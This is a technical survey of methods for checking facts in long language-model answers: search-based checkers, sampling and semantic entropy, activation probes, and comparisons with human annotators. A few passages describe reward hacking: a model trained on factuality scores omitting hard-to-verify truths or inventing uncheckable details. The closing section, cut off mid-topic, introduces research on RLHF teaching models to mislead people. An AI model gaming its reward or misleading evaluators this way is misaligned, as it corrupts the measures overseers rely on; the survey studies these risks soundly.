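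Wang and colleagues report that SAFE used 125 calls and 94 searches per answer to check 94 claims. Their answers averaged 31 sentences, so one call per sentence and one per claim would add up to 125. By the arithmetic above, the full procedure with five searches per claim would need about 780 calls and 470 searches, so either they ran a reduced version of SAFE or they left some calls out of the count.

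A second search improved Wang and colleagues' own system by helping it catch more unsupported sentences. Without it, a verifier based on GPT-4o-mini recognised only 16% of the sentences that human labels marked as not supported. The second search raised this to 52%. Giving the verifier 20 results instead of ten lowered the figure from 16% to 11%, and giving it excerpts from the full pages lowered it to 9%, perhaps because more text on the same topic gives the verifier more chances to find a false match.

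### When "unsupported" means "not found"

Search results rarely contradict a claim. Song and colleagues' annotators labelled 320 claims from model answers, using search results as evidence. They marked 176 as supported (55%) and only nine as contradicted (2.8%). For 128 claims (40%), the results left some part of the claim unsettled, and for the remaining seven, the results conflicted with each other. So the evidence was missing or incomplete for 89% of the 144 claims that VeriScore would call unsupported.

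Song and colleagues took 15 of the inconclusive claims, read the full web pages and searched further, but 11 remained open. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another, and judged two too vague to check. The sample is small, but it suggests that the short snippets are not the main obstacle. In a separate check, one unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. It might be true, but none of the results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

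A simple model shows how treating "not found" as false affects the score. Let p be the share of an answer's claims that are true, s the probability that the checker accepts a true claim, and e the probability that it accepts a false one. The expected factual precision is then

measured precision = p·s + (1 − p)·e.

Suppose that 90% of a model's claims are true and that the checker accepts one false claim in ten. The share of true claims it accepts, s, might be 0.95 for a famous subject, about whom evidence is easy to find, and 0.5 for an obscure one.

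| | Famous subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 90% | 90% |
| Measured precision | 86.5% | 46% |
| Unsupported claims that are actually false | 67% | 17% |

The model is equally accurate about the well-known and the obscure subject, but its score for the obscure one is about half as high, and five out of six claims marked as unsupported there are true. Missing evidence could explain some of the gap that Min and colleagues found between well-known and obscure people, because obscure people tend to have shorter Wikipedia articles. It is unlikely to explain all of the gap, since models also have less to learn from about such people. If the score is used as a training reward, a model can raise it by leaving out true facts that are hard to look up.

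Keeping the labels separate would avoid some of this. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports written by AI systems, uses the labels "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory". If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label. A developer could then penalise contradicted claims heavily and inconclusive ones lightly or not at all. But a model trained this way could learn to invent details too obscure for any source to contradict.

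In a grounding test, by contrast, "not found" is a valid reason to reject a claim. A summary of a report should contain only what the report supports, so an added fact is an error even if it is true. Oukelmoun and colleagues combine the claim scores with a geometric mean, so a single score near zero sharply lowers the result. Two claims scoring 0.95 and 0.01 have a geometric mean of about 0.10, which is low enough for the detector to flag the answer.

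### How accurate verifiers are

Song and colleagues used their 320 labelled claims to choose a verifier for VeriScore. Of the large models they prompted, GPT-4o matched the annotators best, so they trained Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model, on GPT-4o's verdicts. The trained model reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels. The annotators agreed well with each other, giving the same verdict on 82% of the 50 claims that three people labelled. Both the verifier and the annotators judged claims from the search results alone, so the F1 score measures how accurately the verifier judges whether those results support a claim, not whether the claim is true.

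In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test. They gave 13 verifiers 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 existing benchmarks and asked whether each document supported its statement. They also checked the benchmarks' labels by having four language models judge every pair. When a model disagreed with the original label, three automated judges examined its reasoning, and if all three found it sound, two people reviewed the pair.

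That left 344 pairs for the reviewers. In 117 of them the original label was wrong, and in 159 the right answer was ambiguous. Only the remaining 68 were mistakes by the models. Those 276 pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels make up about 16% of the test set, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. Also, no one reviewed the other 1,405 pairs by hand.

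Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much the verifier may infer. In one, the document calls a football team "United" and the statement calls it the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. The document supports the statement only if the verifier may use knowledge of the nickname. In other cases, the statement rounds the document's 1000.3 to 1000, or gives a full name where the document gives only part of it.

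Cleaning the labels changed the ranking. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 for the two labels so that each counts equally.

| Verifier | Original labels | After cleaning | Ambiguous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, ranked above o1 on the original labels and well below it after cleaning. In the last column, the low scores of models similar to the screening models are partly due to selection, because a pair could enter the ambiguous set only if a language model had disagreed with its label. The same selection could favour large language models in the cleaned set, since every correction matched a model's verdict. Seo and colleagues left the four screening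 models out of the ranking, and people confirmed each correction, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

Adding nine worked examples to the instructions improved all but one of the language models, and o1 then scored highest, at 88.7. MiniCheck was weak on statements that require combining several facts or reading complex data. On CoverBench, a benchmark of such cases, it scored 59.3, compared with 75.1 for o1 with examples. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic multi-step problems, which raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0. Small verifiers matter because a training run may need millions of verdicts.

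These scores are for a verifier that already has the right document. A complete checker must also extract the claims and find the evidence, and its accuracy is much lower. In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared five complete checkers on a new set of 5,020 human-labeled sentences and two smaller scientific sets. FastFact, one of the five, checks claims against the model's own knowledge when it can and searches for evidence only for the rest.

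| Checker | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 94.0 |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9% | 58.4% | 19.6 |
| FastFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 4.7 |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 33.6 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 21.3 |

Every method in this comparison used GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which has its own trained model. Guessing would score 50%. The accuracy figures are averages over the three sets and cover only the sentences that received a verdict, while the search counts come from the largest set. The comparison puts SAFE at a disadvantage because it may have run without its repeated searches. SAFE also produces about three claims per sentence, and one wrongly rejected claim is enough to reject the sentence. ElementCheck's developers ran the test, so its narrow lead over VeriScore is weak evidence that it is more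 accurate.

A stronger model did not reliably help. With GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore's balanced accuracy was 63.7% and ElementCheck's was 65.2%. The two versions of VeriScore did not cover the same sentences, so the comparison isn't strict, but the result fits the view that finding evidence is now a bigger problem than reading it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure with GPT-5 as the underlying model, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original VeriScore.

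### How a verdict goes wrong

Sources can be wrong, and VeriScore's definitions give every source the same weight. One bookseller's page with the wrong year is enough to support a false claim if no other result contradicts it. If a reliable page does contradict it, the verdict becomes inconclusive. One bad page can also change the verdict on a true claim from "supported" to "unsupported". *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicting search results among the recurring reasons for a label to flip.

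Pages that agree on a claim don't always confirm it independently, because they may have copied the same error from one source, such as an encyclopedia entry. If that source was a language model, the checker could confirm a model's mistake with text that the model wrote. Counting pages doesn't help with either problem. A checker would have to trace where each page got its information, and neither VeriScore nor SAFE does this.

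Facts that change over time cause checkers to reject true claims and accept false ones. If an answer names the new head of a company, a checker with last year's copy of Wikipedia will reject the claim. If the answer names the previous head, a live search may find an old article that supports it. Adding a date to the claim during extraction helps, but only if the question or answer makes clear which date the claim refers to.

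An open-ended query can return evidence about a namesake, as with the two Millers. Wegener's brother Kurt, also a meteorologist, took over the Greenland expedition after Alfred's death, so a snippet saying that "the meteorologist Wegener" led it in 1931 could seem to support a false claim about Alfred. FActScore largely prevents this by taking its evidence from a single article.

A snippet can also match a claim's topic without supporting its details, as the one about the 1929 journey does. In other cases, the evidence confirms the facts in a claim but not the connection between them. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Pages may confirm both the victory and the reputation without stating that one strengthened the other. The verifier must infer the link or call the claim unsupported, and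 is seldom told how much inference is acceptable.

Finally, a verifier may answer from memory. Asked about Wegener's death, it may recall the year 1930 and reject the claim even if the search failed. That verdict is correct, but it hides the lack of evidence. On an obscure subject, the verifier's memory is less reliable and may contain the same falsehood that produced the error. Theologitis and colleagues found that both commercial and open models had trouble reporting that there was no evidence to decide a claim.

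Some checkers deliberately judge some claims from memory. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that judges a group of related claims directly when its confidence is high, searches when it is low, and stores the evidence for reuse. This saves searches, but the checker's accuracy then depends on how well its confidence is calibrated. *EAVer* therefore reports a "false support rate", which tracks unsupported claims that the system labels as supported. An overall accuracy figure can hide these errors, since most claims in a typical answer are true.

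When a verifier fails, it can be hard to tell what went wrong. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of verifiers on medical answers into categories and compares human labels with a model's. The labels matched in 80.8% of 120 cases about how the verifier interpreted evidence, but in only 66.7% of 180 cases about which evidence it selected.

### Speed and cost

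The original VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims from a typical answer of 14 sentences. This yields 23 claims, and verifying each one takes one search and one call. Rajendhran and colleagues put the total at about 60 calls and 100 seconds per answer. Using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. The open models they trained avoid the model fees, but users still have to wait for the results.

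VeriFastScore extracts and verifies claims in a single model call. Before extracting any claims, it runs a search for each sentence of the answer and puts all the snippets into one prompt with the answer. This evidence averages about 186 snippets and 4,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then lists the claims and labels each one. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on VeriScore's output for about 9,000 answers. The training was necessary because GPT-4o, given a few worked examples, found no claims in 29% of the answers.

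The reported speed-up of VeriFastScore over VeriScore is 6.6 times. In the same study, VeriScore took 104 seconds on average and VeriFastScore took 23, a ratio of about 4.5, so the 6.6 may be an average of the ratios for individual answers. Most of the time saved came from the model calls, which fell from 83 seconds to 9.5. Searching by sentence saved less because the system still has to wait for Google.

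VeriFastScore's scores for single answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, and its average scores for 12 models had a correlation of 0.94. The two agreed less on individual claims. VeriFastScore missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave a different label to another 17.6%, which is about one in five of the claims that both extracted. These differences partly cancel out when a researcher ranks models, but they matter to a reader who wants to know which sentence is false. VeriScore also makes mistakes, and a model trained to imitate it will learn some of them.

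Chen and colleagues kept VeriScore's separate steps but ran the work within each step in parallel. Their version extracts claims from all the sentences at once, sends searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and verifies the claims in a batch. Llama 3.3 70B, running on a pool of machines, does the extraction and verification. These changes cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough for the checker to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. They still used the original VeriScore for their final evaluation, partly to show that the model had not just adapted to the faster version.

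Running the steps in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of searches or verdicts. At 23 claims per answer, a training run that scores 100,000 answers still needs 2.3 million of each. The computing time per verdict also varies widely between models. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, five open models each judged 27,751 medical claims with evidence from four search methods, or about 111,000 verdicts per model. On one A100 graphics processor, Gemma 3 27B took 23 hours, or 0.7 seconds per verdict, while Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size, took 147 hours.

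## Detecting errors from the model itself, without outside evidence

Searching for evidence on every claim takes time, and on obscure subjects the search often finds nothing that supports or refutes the claim. Two families of methods skip the search and look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. The first has the model answer again several times and measures how much the answers disagree. The second reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes each token.

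The simplest sign of uncertainty is the probability that the model gave to its own words. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which a model gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions, so whichever one it writes is likely to be wrong. However, a word can also have a low probability because other words would express the same fact. A model that gives a high probability to 1930 as the year Wegener died may still split the probability of the verb between "died" and "perished". Some companies also don't release their models' probabilities.

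### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT needs only the text of the model's answers. The model writes its main answer with the randomness turned off, then 20 sample answers to the same question with the randomness turned up. For each sentence in the main answer, a second model checks whether each sample supports it. The sentence's score is the share of samples that don't. If 15 of 20 sample biographies of Wegener support the sentence that he died in Greenland in 1930, that sentence scores 0.25. If only four support a sentence that dates his book to 1920, that sentence scores 0.8. A sample that leaves a fact out also counts as not supporting it, so a true but minor detail can get a high score too.

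Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators read the 1,908 sentences and found false information in 73% of them. The test measured how well each method ranked the false sentences above the true ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Random guessing would have scored 73, the percentage of sentences that were false. A harder task was to find the sentences that were entirely wrong, excluding passages that were completely made up. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 on this task, and random guessing would have scored 29.7.

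The same study also compared this method directly with outside evidence, which few studies do. The judging model read the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples. It did about as well at finding false sentences (93.6) and clearly better on the harder task (65.3). Its correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. One paragraph of evidence was therefore at least as useful as 20 samples, although the subjects were all people with long Wikipedia articles.

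### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. The model answers one question several times, and a program puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. "He died in 1930" and "Wegener's death was in 1930" go together despite the different words. The semantic entropy is −Σ P ln P, the same calculation that Huang applied to groups of claims, except that P is now the share of answers in each cluster. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it instead of counting all answers equally, and the two perform about the same. Suppose a model answers "When did Alfred Wegener die?" ten times:

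| Answers | Clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten say 1930 | 1 | 0 |
| Six say 1930, three say 1929, one says 1931 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Three say 1930, three say November 1930, three say 1929, one says 1931 | 4 | 1.31 |
| All ten give different years | 10 | 2.30 |

The third row shows a weakness in the clustering. "November 1930" implies "1930", but "1930" doesn't imply "November 1930", so the two go into separate clusters and the model looks less certain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues report a case like this, in which some answers gave a full launch date for a television service and others gave only the year.

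The tests of semantic entropy covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers about a sentence long. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

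A paragraph is harder, because if the model rewrites a sentence about Wegener, one version may cover his family and the next his career. The versions differ without any doubt about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues get around this by turning claims into questions:

1. A model splits the paragraph into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "When did Wegener's book first appear?"
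3. The original model reads the preceding text and answers each question three times in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, a program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The procedure worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The test used 150 claims, 45 of which were false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people. Most of the procedure's errors came from the second step, because some questions did not address the main point of the claim.

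The formula also doesn't account for which cluster contains the claim. If the claim gives 1920 and all three new answers give 1915, the entropy is 0.56. If one of the three gives 1920 instead, the entropy rises to 0.69, although the claim now has more support. SelfCheckGPT doesn't have this problem because it counts agreement with the claim.

### Questioning each claim separately

Sampled answers can also agree because they all start from the same wrong guess. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, asked Llama 3.3 70B about Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, and three of its five answers described an Irish architect. One of those answers credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model output "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

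IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) builds on that difference. The model writes five long answers and splits them into claims. It then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question three times without seeing the long answer. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure shows the model the preceding text, so a false premise in that text could influence the new answers. In IUQ, the model next estimates how much its short answers contradict the claim and earlier claims. A claim counts as uncertain if few of the five long answers support it, or if the short answers contradict it. A contradiction also raises the uncertainty of later claims, with less effect on claims further away.

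The same model performs every step, and its judgments are noisy. For example, it rated the short answer "He is an architect" as 50% contradictory to the claim that Byrne "is an Irish architect".

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 other topics, and used GPT-4o to check the claims against Wikipedia. On the biographies, IUQ's average AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for counting how many of the five answers supported a claim. On the other topics, the figures were 0.740 and 0.723. For GPT-4o's biographies, IUQ did no better than the strongest earlier method (0.748 against 0.749), probably because GPT-4o's short answers rarely contradicted its biographies, so the extra questions added little information.

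Most of the gain came from the questions. When Fan and colleagues tested the parts separately on four models, the questions added about 0.024 to the AUROC on biographies, and passing the uncertainty on to later claims added only 0.007. That fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a false opening sentence didn't make the rest of GPT-4o's biographies less accurate. An early mistake as large as getting Byrne's profession wrong spoils everything after it, but such mistakes may be uncommon.

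### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains one on thousands of long answers with the errors marked. The researchers asked open models for detailed answers about medicine, law, famous people and other subjects, and encouraged them to include names, dates and references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked each such item, or entity, as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels both counted as hallucinated.

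They chose entities over claims because an entity appears word for word in the answer, so each of its tokens can be labeled. For example, the answer contains "1920" but may not contain the exact wording of the rewritten claim "Wegener's book first appeared in 1920".

While the model writes, each token produces a list of activations h in a layer near the end of the network. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

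where w is a list of weights and b a single number, both learned from the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest p of any token in it. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the final digits, so training gradually shifts from scoring every token to scoring the highest one. Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustments, known as LoRA adapters, to the model's own layers. This can change what the model writes, so they tested a penalty that keeps its output close to the original.

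The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had no medical dialogues or mathematics problems in their training data.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes lead by a wide margin on long answers, but the test favours them in two ways. The same search procedure produced the labels for both training and testing, so a probe scores higher if it learns that procedure's patterns, including its mistakes. The test also didn't use the question-based version of semantic entropy designed for paragraphs. Instead, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before each entity and had the model continue ten times, which is close to the resampling that Farquhar and colleagues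 had rejected because it picks up differences unrelated to the facts.

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, however, semantic entropy did better, scoring 0.79 against 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations. Their classifier had at most 400 training examples per dataset, whereas Obeso and colleagues had thousands of long answers with many labels in each. The classifier also did worse on types of question it hadn't trained on. The amount and kind of training data seem the most likely explanation for the reversal, though nobody has compared the two setups directly.

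Training on long answers is especially important. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. The gap was under 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on trivia. Probes also worked on text from other models, typically scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Someone without access to a commercial model's internals could therefore check its answers for errors by running them through an open model with a probe attached.

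Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for reading its activations. When Obeso and colleagues asked the Llama models whether a sentence in their own long answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models to answer this question barely helped. The activations evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the models' verbal answers.

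A probe for entities could flag the date 1920 in the first Wegener answer, but it can miss the claim that most geologists accepted his theory, because that claim contains no false name or number. The probes catch some errors in how real things relate to each other, because the labels sometimes cover a whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues don't claim to detect these errors reliably.

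### Cost and delay

Doing without searches doesn't always make checking cheaper. For a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, the procedures above imply these counts:

| Method | Texts a language model must generate | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 37 | 23 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 300 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy for paragraphs | 461 | 0 |
| Probe | 0 | 0 |

Many of these texts are only a word or two long, and a system can generate them in parallel. Another version of SelfCheckGPT replaces the judging model with a small classifier. It needs only 20 texts and scored almost as well, 92.5 against 93.4. IUQ is among the methods that use the most tokens. By Fan and colleagues' figures, scoring five answers on one topic takes about 250,000 tokens, not counting the step that grades the claims against Wikipedia.

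Running a probe while the model writes an answer takes almost no extra computation, and the probe can flag an entity as soon as it appears. Sampling methods and evidence-based checkers can run only after there is text to check, and the original VeriScore takes about 100 seconds per answer. Training a probe, however, requires labels that depend on paid web searches. A probe's speed makes it attractive as a reward in reinforcement learning, while the confidence scores from sampling can rank answers for preference training.

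The accuracy of the two approaches is hard to compare because AUROC measures how well a method ranks claims, whereas the figures for VeriScore and ElementCheck measure how often a final verdict is right. Obeso and colleagues also treat a search-based checker's labels as the truth, so their test can show how closely a probe agrees with the checker but can't show that the probe is more accurate.

### Uncertain claims and false claims

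A model that learned the date 1920 from many bad web pages may give it in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then zero, and SelfCheckGPT finds full agreement. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases because they aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong and arbitrary answers that would change with a different random seed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors a model repeats across samples stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger. Four representative detection methods, some of which didn't rely on consistency, all had trouble with these errors. A probe that also drew on a second model did better, probably because two models don't share all their mistakes.

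Uncertainty can also flag a true claim. If a model has only partly learned the name of a ship on Wegener's first expedition, its samples will vary even when the main answer is right.

Kim, Gal and colleagues argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) that the field has mixed up the two problems. They reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers given without any expression of doubt, and sort these by asking the same question in other words and with other settings. If some version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. They re-evaluated 14 recent methods and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", more often than confident errors. Part of a detector's measured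 success may therefore come from errors that the answer's own wording already warns readers about.

Probes have a better chance of catching a confident error, since their training labels mark errors whether or not the model would repeat them. Kim and colleagues find that internal signals are more informative than the model's output for errors that no rewording corrects. It is less clear what a probe detects. It may respond to unfamiliarity, because models invent more about names they have rarely seen. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and only secondarily whether the result is true. The transfer between models would fit this view, because the same names should be unfamiliar to models trained on similar text. The results on mathematics fit it less well, since a wrong sum needn't contain anything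 rare.

The training labels can also teach a probe to treat obscure facts as false. Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, and their labelling procedure found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. The probe learns this bias if the wrongly marked entities are mostly ones that a search can't easily confirm, which is more likely because the procedure counts "insufficient information" as an error. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them.

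Defenders of these methods can reply that uncertainty can be useful even though it isn't the same as falsity. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using it to warn the user, decline a question or trigger a search. Declining currently means losing many correct answers, too. In a test on short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold, and they had to lose about half of the correct answers to reduce wrong ones meaningfully.

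The probes are better used to trigger a search than to warn readers. At a setting where it wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the stronger probe catches 72% of the false ones in long answers. If 100 of 1,000 entities are false, it flags 72 of those and 90 true ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong, which would annoy a reader. But a checker that searched for only the 162 flagged entities would run about a sixth as many searches as one that checked them all, and could still find up to 72 of the 100 errors. The other 28 would go unchecked, and they probably include many of the errors that the model states most confidently. Searching for a random sample of the unflagged entities too would give an estimate of how many errors are missed.

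## Human annotators and automated checkers compared

Researchers measure the accuracy of checkers and probes against labels they treat as correct. Many of those labels come from people, who also make mistakes, especially when they have only seconds for each claim. Developers no longer need a person to judge every claim in a long answer, but they still need people to find out how often the checker is wrong, which takes more care than quick annotation allows.

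### How people label a long answer

For FActScore's human study, Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across nationalities and levels of fame, and used InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI to generate a biography of each. One group of annotators corrected the claims that InstructGPT had extracted from these biographies, splitting them in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group labelled each claim as irrelevant to the person, supported by English Wikipedia, or not supported.

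The second group were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills and had passed a two-hour test. They earned $15 to $25 an hour, and each answer cost $4. At those wages, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or roughly half a minute per claim.

Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the material. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Only 21% of their disagreements were plain mistakes. About 70% were debatable cases that more careful annotators could still disagree about, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" because he produced one music video.

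Chiang hired three freelancers with similar experience for the study of ambiguous names. Pairs of them agreed on 74% to 85% of claims, depending on the model. They earned $2 per paragraph and spent three to five minutes checking its 21 claims, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim. This speed may explain the lower agreement, but biographies that mix up people with the same name are also harder to judge.

Labelling small pieces of text seems to help human annotators. In *LongEval* (2023), a study of long summaries, annotators agreed more when they judged short units than when they gave each summary a single rating. The two methods ranked the summarising systems similarly.

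Min and colleagues also checked whether relying on Wikipedia had made their annotators too strict. They searched the whole web for evidence on 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for only three. If the same 10% rate held for the most obscure people in the study, ChatGPT's precision on them would rise from 16% to about 24%, still far below its 80% for the best-known. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore explain little of the difference, although 30 claims give only a rough estimate.

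### A good average from unreliable verdicts

Min and colleagues report that their automated FActScore comes within two percentage points of the human score. The table compares two of their checkers, both of which test claims against passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The LLaMA checker also hides each word of the claim and estimates how likely that word is. It accepts a claim only if the claim passes both tests.

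| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision by human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision by the ChatGPT checker | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Precision by the LLaMA checker | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| F1 for finding unsupported claims, ChatGPT checker | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| F1 for finding unsupported claims, LLaMA checker | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |

Neither checker, nor any other variant in the study, comes within two points of the human score for all three models. The published figure requires using the LLaMA checker for the first two models and a different one for PerplexityAI, a choice nobody can make without the human scores. The ranking is more reliable, since both checkers put the three models in the right order. On a larger set of biographies written by 12 models and by people, the two checkers' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

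The ChatGPT checker is better at judging individual claims, but its averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are worse because most of its mistakes are accepting unsupported claims. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. A checker that wrongly rejects ten true claims and wrongly accepts ten false ones reports a precision of 60%, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. One that wrongly accepts eight false claims and makes no other mistakes reports 68%. The first checker may be more useful for ranking models, but the second is better for any training method that rewards or penalises individual claims.

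The annotators had an advantage over the ChatGPT checker partly because they could read the whole page, while the checker was given only retrieved passages. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the checker's mistakes and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence.

### SAFE against crowdworkers

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, their checker that searches Google repeatedly, with human labels for about 16,000 claims. The two agreed on 72% of them, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. Wei and colleagues then researched a random 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full access to the web, and found SAFE right in 76. They described this performance as "superhuman".

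In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker. He compared the claim to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. The human labels came from Min and colleagues' study, which used freelancers with some fact-checking experience. Marcus's main point still holds, though, because the freelancers worked fast and could use only Wikipedia. If Wikipedia omitted a true fact and a Google search turned it up, the comparison counted a human error even though the annotator had followed the instructions.

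If SAFE and the annotators were correct whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators at most 79%. However, nobody checked the labels they agreed on, and the 76% comes from a sample of 100, so it has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

In later tests, a checker called BAFE, built by Zhao and colleagues, agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did. BAFE makes one search per claim and processes the top five results carefully. In one of their examples, repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* was nominated for 50 Academy Awards, a claim that a person who follows films would probably have rejected without searching.

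A study described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* compared 15 models with professional fact-checkers on political claims. The models had to predict the ratings that PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. They struggled, but did better with curated evidence. PolitiFact's scale has six levels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so a model could fail by choosing a neighbouring level. That makes the task harder than deciding whether an encyclopedic claim has support, and we can't infer from the result how SAFE would compare with a professional on biographies.

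### What agreement with a grader can establish

OpenAI similarly checked the grading model behind its GPT-5 error rates, published in August 2025. People independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The system card's description of this check omits the number of claims, the people's qualifications, and whether OpenAI's reviewers knew which verdict came from the grader.

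Agreement of 75% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. If the grader and the human annotators made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 75% of claims if both were 85% accurate, or if one was 95% accurate and the other 78%. A fair review of the disagreements can establish which is more accurate, but it can't find claims that both got wrong, and a falsehood that appears on several websites could easily mislead both.

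The 75% agreement is also surprisingly low given the published error rates. The grader flagged about 13% of claims by o3 and GPT-4o. If people flagged no more than that, the two would disagree on 25% of claims only if they almost never flagged the same one. It seems more likely that the sample contained more doubtful claims than ordinary answers do, or that people flagged many claims the grader accepted. If the sample was unusually hard, the 75% understates how often the two would agree on ordinary answers.

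### Errors that people miss

People find a false statement harder to reject when it comes with a convincing argument. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. In this training, a reward model learns to imitate people's judgments of answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher.

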